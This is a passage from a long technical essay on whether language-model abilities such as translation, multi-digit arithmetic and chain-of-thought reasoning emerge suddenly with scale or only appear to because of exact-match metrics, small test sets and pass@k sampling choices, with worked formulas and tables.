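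The reply doesn't make the skill trivial, though. A model trained on Bengali text, but not on Bengali sentences paired with English translations, would still have had to connect the two languages by itself, which would be at least as surprising as the Portuguese–Spanish result. Judging the claim requires knowing how many Bengali translations the training text contained. For French, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) counted about 1.9 million instances of translation in PaLM's training data.

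### The language tasks in BIG-Bench

The survey by Wei and colleagues, the obvious source for a threshold claim about translation, includes no translation task in its main list of emergent abilities or its eight graphs of few-shot tasks. The closest material is in an appendix, where the researchers sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a crowdsourced collection of tests for language models, by the shape of their curves. They acknowledged that "near-random" is partly a matter of judgement, so two of them worked together and labelled a task emergent only if both were confident. They sorted the tasks that look most like translation as follows.

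| Task | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|
| Translation of constructed languages ("conlangs") | Smoothly increasing |
| Swedish-to-German proverbs | Smoothly increasing |
| Transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet | Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA |
| Swahili–English proverbs | Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA |
| English–Russian proverbs | Emergent with PaLM |
| Detection of salient translation errors | Flat, no model above random |

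The conlang task is the only one whose name describes translation itself, and performance on it improves smoothly with model scale. It is an unusual kind of translation because most invented languages have little text on the web, so a model would have to rely heavily on the prompt for information about the language.

In the transliteration task, the model turns phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. This differs from translation because it requires knowing how words sound and how people write them, but not a second language. GPT-3's scores on the task rose sharply at around 13 billion parameters, about the same size at which its arithmetic scores did. The survey scored the task with BLEU, so the jump appeared even under a metric that gives some partial credit.

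The proverb tasks are also doubtful tests of translation. The appendix gives only their names, so it is unclear whether the model has to write a translation or match a proverb with its counterpart. In either case, a literal translation is often wrong, because the usual equivalent in another language may share none of the proverb's words. A model that did well would therefore be showing knowledge of sayings as much as an ability to translate.

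The three proverb tasks were also classified in three different ways. If a general ability to translate appeared at a certain scale, one would expect more similar results. The amount of training text doesn't obviously explain the order either, since Russian is far more common on the web than Swahili, yet the Russian task emerged only with PaLM. The differences may come from the design of the individual tests.

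### How translation stayed on the list

Later works still use translation as a standard example of a threshold. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook, names few-shot translation as an ability that appears suddenly once models reach a certain size. It illustrates this with the survey's eight graphs, none of which shows translation. The closest is the graph for phonetic transliteration, which could easily be confused with translation. The book then reports Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to such claims.

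*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) lists translation among the areas where abilities appeared discontinuously, along with arithmetic, reasoning and word-sense disambiguation. It seems to be summarizing the same survey. If so, the summary goes beyond the survey, which found a smooth curve for the only task named as translation.

*LLM2IR* (2026) makes a broader claim, that few-shot and zero-shot learning in general are emergent and typically don't appear in smaller models. It gives translations as an example of what a few-shot prompt might contain. GPT-3's scores from an instruction alone give this claim some support. Its few-shot scores count against the claim, because the model with 350 million parameters already reached 21 BLEU from Romanian to English, which is poor translation but more than half the score of a model 500 times larger.

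## The argument that the metric creates the jump

Claims that an ability appears at a threshold depend on graphs of scores against scale, so they depend on how researchers score the outputs. Wei and colleagues wrote in their 2022 survey that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six BIG-Bench tasks whose scores had jumped, they found that the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers was already falling in the smaller models, while the scores stayed close to random. But they called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to write a long answer.

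A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues expressed this suspicion as a formula with testable predictions and extended it to multiple-choice questions. Their paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument assumes that the loss falls smoothly as the models in a family get larger. Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law to illustrate this, though they don't need that exact form. For a model with $N$ parameters,

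$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{a}, \qquad a < 0,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Since the loss on a token is $-\log p$, the probability of getting one token right is

$$p(N) = e^{-\text{loss}(N)}.$$

Now suppose that the correct answer has $L$ tokens and the model must get all of them right. If its errors on different tokens are independent, the probabilities multiply:

$$\text{exact match}(N) \approx p(N)^{L} = e^{-L \cdot \text{loss}(N)}.$$

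Token edit distance counts the errors instead. Each token is wrong with probability $1 - p$, so the expected distance is

$$\text{edit distance}(N) \approx L\,(1 - p(N)).$$

This ignores tokens that the model adds or leaves out, which would make the distance somewhat larger. The paper's main text gives the distance correctly, but its appendix mistakenly writes it as $L(1-\epsilon)$. Because $\epsilon$ is the probability of an error, the expression should be $L\epsilon$.

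The table shows the formulas' results for a five-token answer, with $a = -0.5$ and $c = 10^8$ chosen only for illustration.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Probability of one correct token | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 3.2 |
| 1 billion | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 100 billion | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.2 |

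The first tenfold increase in size produces the largest gain in per-token accuracy and lowers the edit distance by 1.8. The next tenfold increase produces only half that gain per token, but exact match rises by 40 percentage points, compared with 20 in the first step. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores might conclude that the smallest model can't do the task at all, when it gets more than a third of the tokens right.

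Longer answers make the contrast greater. If the answer has 20 tokens, the smallest of the same four models gets it entirely right about twice in a billion attempts, and the others do so 0.2%, 14% and 53% of the time. The two smaller models appear to lack an ability that the larger ones have.

In this formula, though, a longer answer moves the curve to the right without making it steeper on the usual graph, where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the model's size by ten. With $a = -0.5$, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to get five tokens right as often as a smaller model gets one right, and 400 times as many for 20 tokens. Whether the graph shows a jump therefore depends partly on which sizes someone tested. Miranda, one of the paper's three authors, said in an interview that even a one-token answer can produce a sharp-looking curve, because its accuracy is already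 an exponential function of the loss.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the model only has to prefer the correct option to the others. With two options, a model gets no credit on a question until its probability for the correct one passes 0.5, even though its Brier score improves before then. This explanation covers the classification tasks that Wei and colleagues thought a lack of partial credit couldn't explain. But averaging over many questions smooths out the individual steps, so the test score will jump only if the probability passes 0.5 on many questions at about the same model size.

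### How a low score becomes zero

Schaeffer and colleagues also blame small test sets. A test with 100 problems can only give scores in steps of 1%. They compare this to estimating how often a coin lands heads. After one toss the estimate must be 0 or 1, and after two it must be 0, 0.5 or 1.

In the worked example, the smallest model gets 0.7% of the five-token answers right. On a test of 100 problems, it has about an even chance of scoring zero. On a test of 1,000 problems, it would get about seven right on average and would almost never score zero.

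The difference between 0.7% and zero matters because a low score can still be used for extrapolation. According to the formula, $-\log(\text{exact match})$ is $L$ times the loss. For the four models it is 5, 1.6, 0.5 and 0.16, so it falls by the same proportion from each model to the next. Someone who had measured the two smallest models accurately could estimate the other two. A score of zero has no logarithm, and no one could predict from a row of zeros when the scores will rise.

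When answers are long, a different metric is the only practical remedy, because testing would take too many problems. With 20-token answers, the smallest model would need about 500 million problems to get one right on average.

The choice of model sizes can also create an apparent jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI offered GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the second largest, so even a steady improvement between the two would look like a single large step.

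Wei agrees that with enough intermediate model sizes the improvement would probably look continuous, since one extra parameter won't take a model from guessing to 90% accuracy. But he finds it notable that performance stays flat up to some size and only then starts to rise. To address the objection that the logarithmic axis creates the bend, he redrew the survey's graph of BIG-Bench arithmetic with a linear axis, and GPT-3's jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there.

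### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the formula on the four GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two solved examples. The survey lists addition with four or five digits as an ability that appears only at 175 billion parameters, so the addition problems tested an ability that had been claimed as emergent.

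Exact-match scores on four- or five-digit answers jumped as models got larger, but when the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, performance improved gradually. As predicted, accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each added digit, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to answer length.

They also generated more test problems and scored the answers by exact match again. All four models, including the smallest, now scored above chance on both tasks. Chance is a low bar here, since a random four-digit number would be right only about once in 9,000 attempts. But for the argument to hold, the small models' scores only have to be low and measurable rather than zero.

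This is the best evidence for the metric explanation, because the researchers changed the scoring but kept the same outputs. However, it covers only four models, and a smooth line through four points can't rule out a sudden change somewhere between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

The smooth improvement in edit distance shows that the models' outputs gradually get closer to the right answer, but not that the models gradually learn to multiply. A model could learn to get the last digit of a product right without being able to multiply, because that digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. It might also guess the first digit from the rough size of the numbers. Edit distance gives credit for both. A procedure such as carrying could still appear quite suddenly inside the network while the easier digits improve steadily.

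### Which metrics the jumps came from

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't run the same test on PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because outside researchers had no access to query these models, so they analyzed the published BIG-Bench results instead. Jumps that came from the models should appear under every reasonable metric, while jumps that came from the scoring should appear mostly under a few strict ones.

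The argument starts with an "emergence score" from the BIG-Bench paper. The score divides the difference between the highest and lowest performance by the typical change from one model size to the next, calculated as the square root of the median squared change. It is negative if the best result comes from a smaller model than the worst result. Five models that score 1, 2, 1, 2 and 40, from smallest to largest, get an emergence score of 39. If they score 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41, they get 4.

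At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence by this emergence score. The score may favour strict metrics, though, because it becomes very large when several small models all get exactly zero and the typical change is tiny. The researchers treated a high score only as a hint, and also used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand. Those abilities appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability.

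The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most of the emergent ones will too, whatever causes the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues don't give that share. They make a better argument when they point out that BIG-Bench often scores a task with several metrics, and that the jumps were missing from the other metrics.

Rescoring the LaMDA models' outputs avoids this problem. BIG-Bench had published those outputs, so the researchers could use the Brier score to rescore tasks where LaMDA's performance jumped under multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared. This is the same kind of evidence as the arithmetic test, but for questions that don't require a long answer. It doesn't show that the metric creates the jump in every task, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings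 of models, reports sharp transitions under continuous metrics as well.

Schaeffer and colleagues also classify BLEU as a sharp metric, although it gives some partial credit. They show that a three-word output identical to its reference can score zero, because it contains no four-word sequence to match. In their simulations, a small rise in the error rate per token, for example from 5% to 10%, lowered BLEU a great deal. If errors are independent, that rise reduces the chance that a given four-word sequence is correct from 81% to 66%. A jump under BLEU, such as the one in the phonetic transliteration task, is therefore weaker evidence of a sudden change than it might seem.

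The researchers also warn that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few will look like jumps by chance. They count about a million combinations, from at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. Those figures multiply to about 88,000, and few tasks use every metric, but the warning holds even with a much smaller number.

### Producing jumps in vision models

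Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of sudden abilities in networks that process images, which made these networks a good place to test whether a metric can create a jump. If strict metrics cause jumps, choosing a strict metric should produce one in these networks too.

One experiment used autoencoders, which compress an image into a small set of numbers and then rebuild it approximately from those numbers. As the researchers increased the number of units in the compressed layer, the average error on a standard set of photographs fell smoothly. They then counted the images whose error was below a cutoff. With certain cutoffs, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly.

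In another experiment, they trained networks of several sizes to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy on single digits rose gradually with network size. The same networks showed a jump when they got credit only for classifying every digit in a set correctly. If accuracy on single digits rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of getting ten out of ten right rises from about 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The researchers got a similar result when they trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to classify sequences of handwritten characters.

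Miranda described this as an intervention because the researchers changed only the metric and the jump appeared. The experiment proves that a strict metric is enough to produce a jump, but not that strict metrics produced the jumps in language models. The result with digits also follows almost directly from arithmetic. The test images are independent of one another, so the formula fits them much better than it fits the tokens in a sentence.

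### What the argument takes for granted

The formula for exact match assumes that a model's errors on different tokens are independent and that every token is equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues say that both assumptions are false, but they keep them because the resulting curves look like the published ones.

Assuming that errors are independent makes a large difference to the exact-match score but none to the expected edit distance. The model that gets 73% of tokens right gets 21% of five-token answers entirely right if its errors are independent. That figure rises to 73% if each answer is either completely right or completely wrong, and falls to zero if every answer contains at least one error. The expected edit distance is 1.4 in all three cases, because the average number of wrong tokens doesn't depend on how they are distributed.

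More recent work suggests that errors are not independent. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three large models on eight kinds of repetitive task, such as arithmetic and reversing a list, using about 200,000 prompts. They found that the independent-error formula fits the data poorly and propose another, in which small errors accumulate and the output goes wrong once they pass a threshold. Under this formula, accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks and falls as tasks get longer. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the reliability of long outputs depends on a few decision points, so an average error rate per token is misleading.

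These studies are about longer tasks, not larger models, so they don't directly test the metric explanation. They make its exact curves less trustworthy, but its basic point is safer. A model can get whole answers right at most as often as it gets their hardest token right, and usually less often.

A more serious problem is the assumption that success on each token improves smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues support it with scaling laws, which describe the average loss over a large amount of text. Addition problems make up a tiny part of that text, so a model could suddenly learn to add and the average would hardly change. The formula shows that smooth progress on a task can look sudden, but not that progress on any particular task is smooth. Researchers have to measure the task itself to find that out, as they did in the tests with GPT-3 and LaMDA.

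The paper discusses two theories that allow for real jumps. In one, the power law changes slope at some scale. In the other, networks learn many separate small skills, and a task that requires several of them becomes possible only once the model has learned all the skills it requires. The final version leaves open the possibility that some abilities appear abruptly while others only seem to.

In a May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. They softened this to "possibly responsible for some" in the published version. In both versions, they say they are not claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

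Schaeffer's public comments went further than either version. In *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, he said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He added that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming", a forecast that experiments with short sums and multiple-choice questions can't support.

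None of the experiments tests chain-of-thought prompting or translation. The GPT-3 models answered directly, in at most five digits. Applying the metric explanation to either ability is therefore an extrapolation.

### Does partial credit matter?

Wei's main reply is that exact match is often the right metric. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. He sees little use in giving partial credit for 37, though it may be closer than −2.591, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. He also thinks a benchmark should measure what people want, because researchers build models to do well on benchmarks.

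Koyejo, the mirage paper's senior author, disagrees. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, he describes checking how well a model predicts the first digit of a sum, then the second, then the third. Miranda compares this to school exams, where a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks. The comparison is a little loose, because a teacher gives those marks for the working, whereas edit distance compares only the digits of the final answer.

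Wei concedes that some tasks that look emergent under exact match improve smoothly under another metric, and he would consider a smoother metric very significant if it let researchers predict exact-match scores. His objection is about what counts as an "ability". If a model has an ability only when it is useful to someone who needs the right answer, the ability can appear late even though the outputs have been improving all along. This view is compatible with everything Schaeffer and colleagues measured.

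They leave some room for this view too, writing that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences and that they know of no studies on whether human judgement itself has a threshold. It probably does for a sum on an invoice. But many readers would rather have a rough translation that keeps most of the meaning than none at all, so the case for an all-or-nothing score depends on the task.

### Tasks that need every step

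The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the mechanism but doesn't think it makes every jump a mirage. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, he imagines an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases gradually with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. Measuring how high she jumps gives a smooth curve, but she still has to jump a metre to clear the hurdle.

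Barak argues that many real tasks are like the hurdle, especially those that involve reasoning. In a long chain of thought, one wrong step can ruin everything after it. The probability of success is then the probability that every step succeeds, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for exact match. They treat the all-or-nothing requirement as a scoring choice by researchers, but Barak argues that it is often part of the task. Changing the metric would show that the steps are improving, but the model still couldn't complete the task.

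*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) shows that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and the model never corrects itself, it can complete about $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ steps before its chance of a perfect run drops to 50%. That is 69 steps when $p$ is 99% and 693 when $p$ is 99.9%, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points per step lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

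They also tested models on a simple task, keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps. When answering without writing out any reasoning, even the best model made a mistake within 15 steps more than half the time. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Recent models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Long tasks can therefore be harder than the formula suggests for some models, and easier for any model that notices and corrects its mistakes.

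Barak concedes that the parts of a task may improve smoothly and predictably, and his argument doesn't require anything new to happen inside the network when the whole task becomes possible. But he points out that researchers may not know what the parts are, particularly before anyone has solved the task. They can easily give partial credit for a sum by comparing the digits, but it is much harder to say in advance which smaller skills a model would need for a long proof, or how close it is to having them all.

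## Chain-of-thought results under other measures

As Barak's argument implies, Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for exact match carries over to chain-of-thought prompting, with steps in place of tokens.

If a problem takes $k$ steps and a model gets each step right with probability $s$, makes independent errors and never corrects them, it reaches the right answer with probability $s^k$. The table applies this to a four-step problem. The direct-answer scores are invented, but they rise slowly, as real ones do on hard word problems.

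| Model | Chance that a step is right ($s$) | Score with a chain of thought ($s^4$) | Score for direct answering (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Large | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.17 |

When the models write out their steps, the small one does slightly worse and the large one does almost four times as well. Two conclusions follow from this by simple reasoning.

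Accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting can overtake accuracy without it even if the underlying ability doesn't change suddenly. The chance of getting a step right rises by the same amount from each model to the next, including where the curves cross. Wei's argument, which relies on chain-of-thought prompting harming small models, is therefore weaker than it looks.

The published scores are compatible with the formula but don't test it, because any set of scores yields some value of the step accuracy $s$. If every GSM8K problem took four steps, PaLM's scores with a chain of thought would imply step accuracies of about 0.45, 0.74 and 0.87 at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The scores of LaMDA's five models would imply about 0.25, 0.37, 0.36, 0.54 and 0.61.

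The other conclusion counts against the metric explanation. Rescaling accuracy can change the shape of a curve, including a jump, but no order-preserving rescaling can remove the crossing, because the method that scores higher at each size still scores higher. Taking logarithms, for example, turns the chain-of-thought scores into −2.8, −1.4 and −0.4, and the direct scores into −2.5, −2.1 and −1.8. The chain-of-thought curve no longer gets steeper as it rises, but it still starts below the other curve and ends above it.

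This holds only for metrics that depend on final accuracy alone. Measuring something else, such as how far a wrong number is from the right one, could move the crossing to another model size or remove it. A metric that rescales each problem's success rate before averaging could do the same, because the rescaled average can rank two methods differently from the original average.

Scores near zero may also be too noisy to show which method is ahead. On a test of 1,000 problems, the smallest PaLM model's GSM8K scores would amount to 49 right answers without a chain of thought and 41 with one, a gap that chance could easily produce. The smallest LaMDA model would get 26 without one and 4 with one, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. LaMDA's two curves therefore do seem to cross, but PaLM's may start at the same level.

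### Scoring the steps

In their survey, Wei and colleagues objected that final-answer scoring "does not explain why the quality of intermediate steps suddenly emerges to above random".

They are right that $s^k$ assumes the rise in $s$ without explaining it. No way of scoring answers can explain why a larger model reasons better. But they also assume that the quality of the steps jumps, and they cite no measurements of that. If the steps improve gradually, the metric explanation accounts for the shape of the curve, which is its purpose.

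In the chain-of-thought paper, Wei and colleagues read 50 right and 50 wrong answers that the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model gave to GSM8K problems, and found a lot of partial progress that its score didn't reflect. The reasoning was sound in 48 of the right answers, so lucky guesses hardly inflated the score. Of the wrong answers, 46% had only a minor fault, such as an arithmetic slip or one missing step, and 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence. The model scored 14.3%, but if these proportions hold for all its answers, it would have passed on about half the problems had nearly correct reasoning been accepted.

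This analysis covers only one model, so it can't show how the results change with model size. For smaller models, the researchers report only a general impression that the chains were fluent but illogical. Their comparison of two PaLM models doesn't show the trend either, because it includes only problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had got wrong, where the larger model could hardly do worse.

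*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) scored individual reasoning steps across many models. Its questions about Korean dates and zodiac signs come from programs that also generate worked solutions, with five steps for dates and up to seven for zodiac signs. In one question, someone says on a national holiday that their birthday was the day before yesterday, and the model has to give the lunar date three days after that birthday. GPT-4o compared each answer with the worked solution and, if the answer was wrong, identified the step containing the error.

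Across 19 models, Son and colleagues found that final scores stayed near zero up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs of training computation and then rose sharply. They left out the five best models and fitted a straight line to the others' accuracy on each step. The line correctly predicted the larger models' accuracy on every step except the last. They suggest that the jump in final scores comes from errors accumulating over the steps, and they expect that dividing the tasks into smaller steps would show steady progress throughout.

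The result favours gradual improvement in the steps, but accumulating errors don't fully explain it. If errors accumulate, the curve should bend a little more at each step, but it stays straight until the last one, which in the zodiac questions is a simple division. The test is also small, with 50 questions of each kind, and GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models tested.

Computation may not explain the jump. Son and colleagues place it between EXAONE 3.5, with 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 14 billion. Qwen2.5 trained on three times as many tokens, so by their formula, which multiplies parameters by tokens, it used only about 1.3 times as much computation. The two models come from different developers, and differences in their training data could matter more than the difference in computation.

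Sinha and colleagues used a graded score, the number of steps a model can complete. On their running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps at once without a chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason before answering, completed more than 100. The advantage of writing out steps therefore doesn't depend on scoring fixed-length problems as entirely right or wrong. But R1 also had extra training, and the comparison involves only one model size.

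Step accuracy declined over long tasks, and part of the decline remained even when models received an error-free record of the earlier turns. In a long chain, $s$ may therefore fall even before the first mistake.

None of these studies compares chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering across model sizes under a continuous metric, or measures the probability that models of different sizes assign to a correct worked solution. No other study that does either has been found. Wei and colleagues' survey measured cross-entropy on the target answers of six BIG-Bench tasks, not on reasoning steps.

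Chain-of-thought and direct prompting are hard to compare fairly because a direct answer contains no steps to score. Researchers could instead measure the probability of reaching the correct answer under each prompt. For a direct answer, they can get this from the model's output probabilities. With a chain of thought, it depends on which chain the model writes, so researchers would have to sample many chains for each problem and average the results.

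### When the untrained model gets many attempts

Repeated sampling is already the main tool in a similar dispute about newer models. Developers train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes a solution, a program checks the final answer, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. This raises accuracy a great deal, but researchers disagree about whether the model has gained a new ability or uses an old one more reliably.

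To find out, they compare the trained model with the base model it started from, and give both many attempts at each problem. The metric pass@$k$ is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time adds 0.01 to the total at $k = 1$ but about 0.92 at $k = 256$.

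Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and gave each the same prompt as its trained counterpart, without examples. The trained models were ahead at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$.

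Yue and colleagues also followed a training run. On the training problems, accuracy at one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On AIME24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, the trained model solved almost no problems that its base model couldn't. They concluded that the base model sets an upper limit on what this kind of training achieves.

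To check whether the base models had simply guessed the answers over so many attempts, the researchers read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

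In the same paper, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on its worked solutions, did better than its base model at every number of attempts. This makes the reinforcement learning result more informative, because it shows that a base model doesn't always catch up when given more attempts.

### Why the curves cross

On a single problem, more attempts can't change which model is ahead, because the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, $1 - (1-p)^k$, always rises with $p$, the chance of success on each attempt. The curves can cross only if training helps on some problems and harms on others. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy at one attempt rises from 17.5% to 45%. With 128 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained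 model will still solve only one.

Yue and colleagues' accuracy figures fit this account. After training, there were more Minerva problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved almost every time, but also more that it never solved. The curves can cross more than once, and *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves an upper limit on the number of crossings.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) finds that most of the crossings reported at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer aren't statistically established at the usual sample sizes. A limit can also distort the comparison if it cuts off one model's answers more often than the other's. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, the crossing remained for two models with 1.5 billion parameters, somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts, but was absent for two models with 7 billion. Yue and colleagues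 mostly used a limit of 16,384 tokens, so their claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones now looks too general.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) avoided large values of $k$ and divided the gain at a single attempt into three parts. Finishing is the gain from completing an answer within the token limit. Reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach is the gain from problems that the trained model solves and the base model gets wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss from problems where the reverse is true.

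Yang compared 20 trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their starting models, which already wrote long chains of thought. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. Most of this change did not come from new knowledge. On problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when given 64,000 tokens.

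Where the starting model already had enough room, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of those results held up after further sampling or a reading of the solutions. But reach is a net figure, so newly lost problems can offset newly solved ones. Yang mentions a study that reports a wider range of solvable problems after prolonged training.

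In the original chain-of-thought experiments, small models often never reached an answer, so their low scores reflect both unfinished chains and wrong answers. Measuring accuracy on only the finished chains could show whether writing out steps harms small models' reasoning or mainly keeps them from answering.

### Evidence for new abilities

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that getting better at individual steps can amount to a new ability. They invented four symbol systems, each with its own rules of calculation, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

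A problem counted as impossible if the base model failed it in all 128 attempts, and as solvable after training if the success rate was at least 12.5%. After training, 22.6% of the impossible problems became solvable, with an average success rate of about 60%. A model's accuracy on whole problems correlated strongly with the product of its accuracies on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

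Wang and colleagues apply the $s^k$ argument to training instead of model size. In their example, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, it solves the problem 17% of the time. They call this a genuinely new capability, although they accept that training may add no new knowledge.

Whether the untrained model in this example lacked the ability depends on how many attempts it gets. At 0.24%, it has about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. The same model could therefore count as incapable under Wang and colleagues' rule but capable in an experiment with more sampling. The change from 0.24% to 17% still matters a great deal to someone who needs an answer and can't check a thousand candidates.

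The models probably also learned something new in the experiment. Average reward was close to zero at the start of training even though each training problem had only one operation, so the models may have had to learn the rules or the answer format before they could become more reliable at applying them. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered. Wang and colleagues cite two other groups, led by Yuan and Cheng, who argue that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills in new ways.

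### Did "aha moments" come from the training?

Part of the argument that reinforcement learning creates new abilities is based on the text the trained models produce. They sometimes stop partway through a solution, flag a possible mistake and try another approach, which people have called an "aha moment". If this behavior came from reinforcement learning, the training would have produced a new way of reasoning and not just more reliable steps.

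Yue and colleagues found similar behaviour in a base model. They sampled 2,048 solutions to the hardest AIME24 questions and picked out correct ones by hand. These tended to be long and to include reflection, although the model had not been trained with reinforcement learning. They also cite studies by groups led by Liu, Zhao and Shah that trace reflective behaviour to base models.

Hand-picked solutions show that a base model can reflect on its work, but not how often it does. Training could still turn a rare behavior into a common one, which would be a large change in practice.

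More reflection doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. When Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, words such as "wait" and "actually" became half as frequent in each solution. On problems the model finished both before and after training, its accuracy stayed about the same.

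## Translation results under other measures

Researchers count a chain-of-thought answer as right only if the final result is correct. A sentence can have many good translations, so they usually score translation with BLEU, which gives partial credit. If emergence is an artifact of the metric, translation scores should rise more gradually with model size than exact-match scores do.

### From matching words to a BLEU score

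As a formula, BLEU is a length penalty $B$ times the geometric mean of four precisions, $P_1$ to $P_4$, which are the shares of one- to four-word sequences that match the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (P_1 P_2 P_3 P_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1 - \ell_{\text{ref}}/\ell_{\text{out}}}\right),$$

where $\ell_{\text{out}}$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ are the total lengths of the outputs and the references. Outputs that are 20% too short lose about 22% of their score.

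Suppose the output has the right length and each word matches the reference with probability $p$, independently of the others. A two-word sequence matches only if both words do, so the four precisions are about $p$, $p^2$, $p^3$ and $p^4$. Then

$$\text{BLEU} \approx (p^{1+2+3+4})^{1/4} = p^{2.5},$$

while the chance of matching a whole 25-word sentence is $p^{25}$.

| Chance that a word matches | BLEU (0 to 1) | Exact match, 25 words |
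|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.00000003 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

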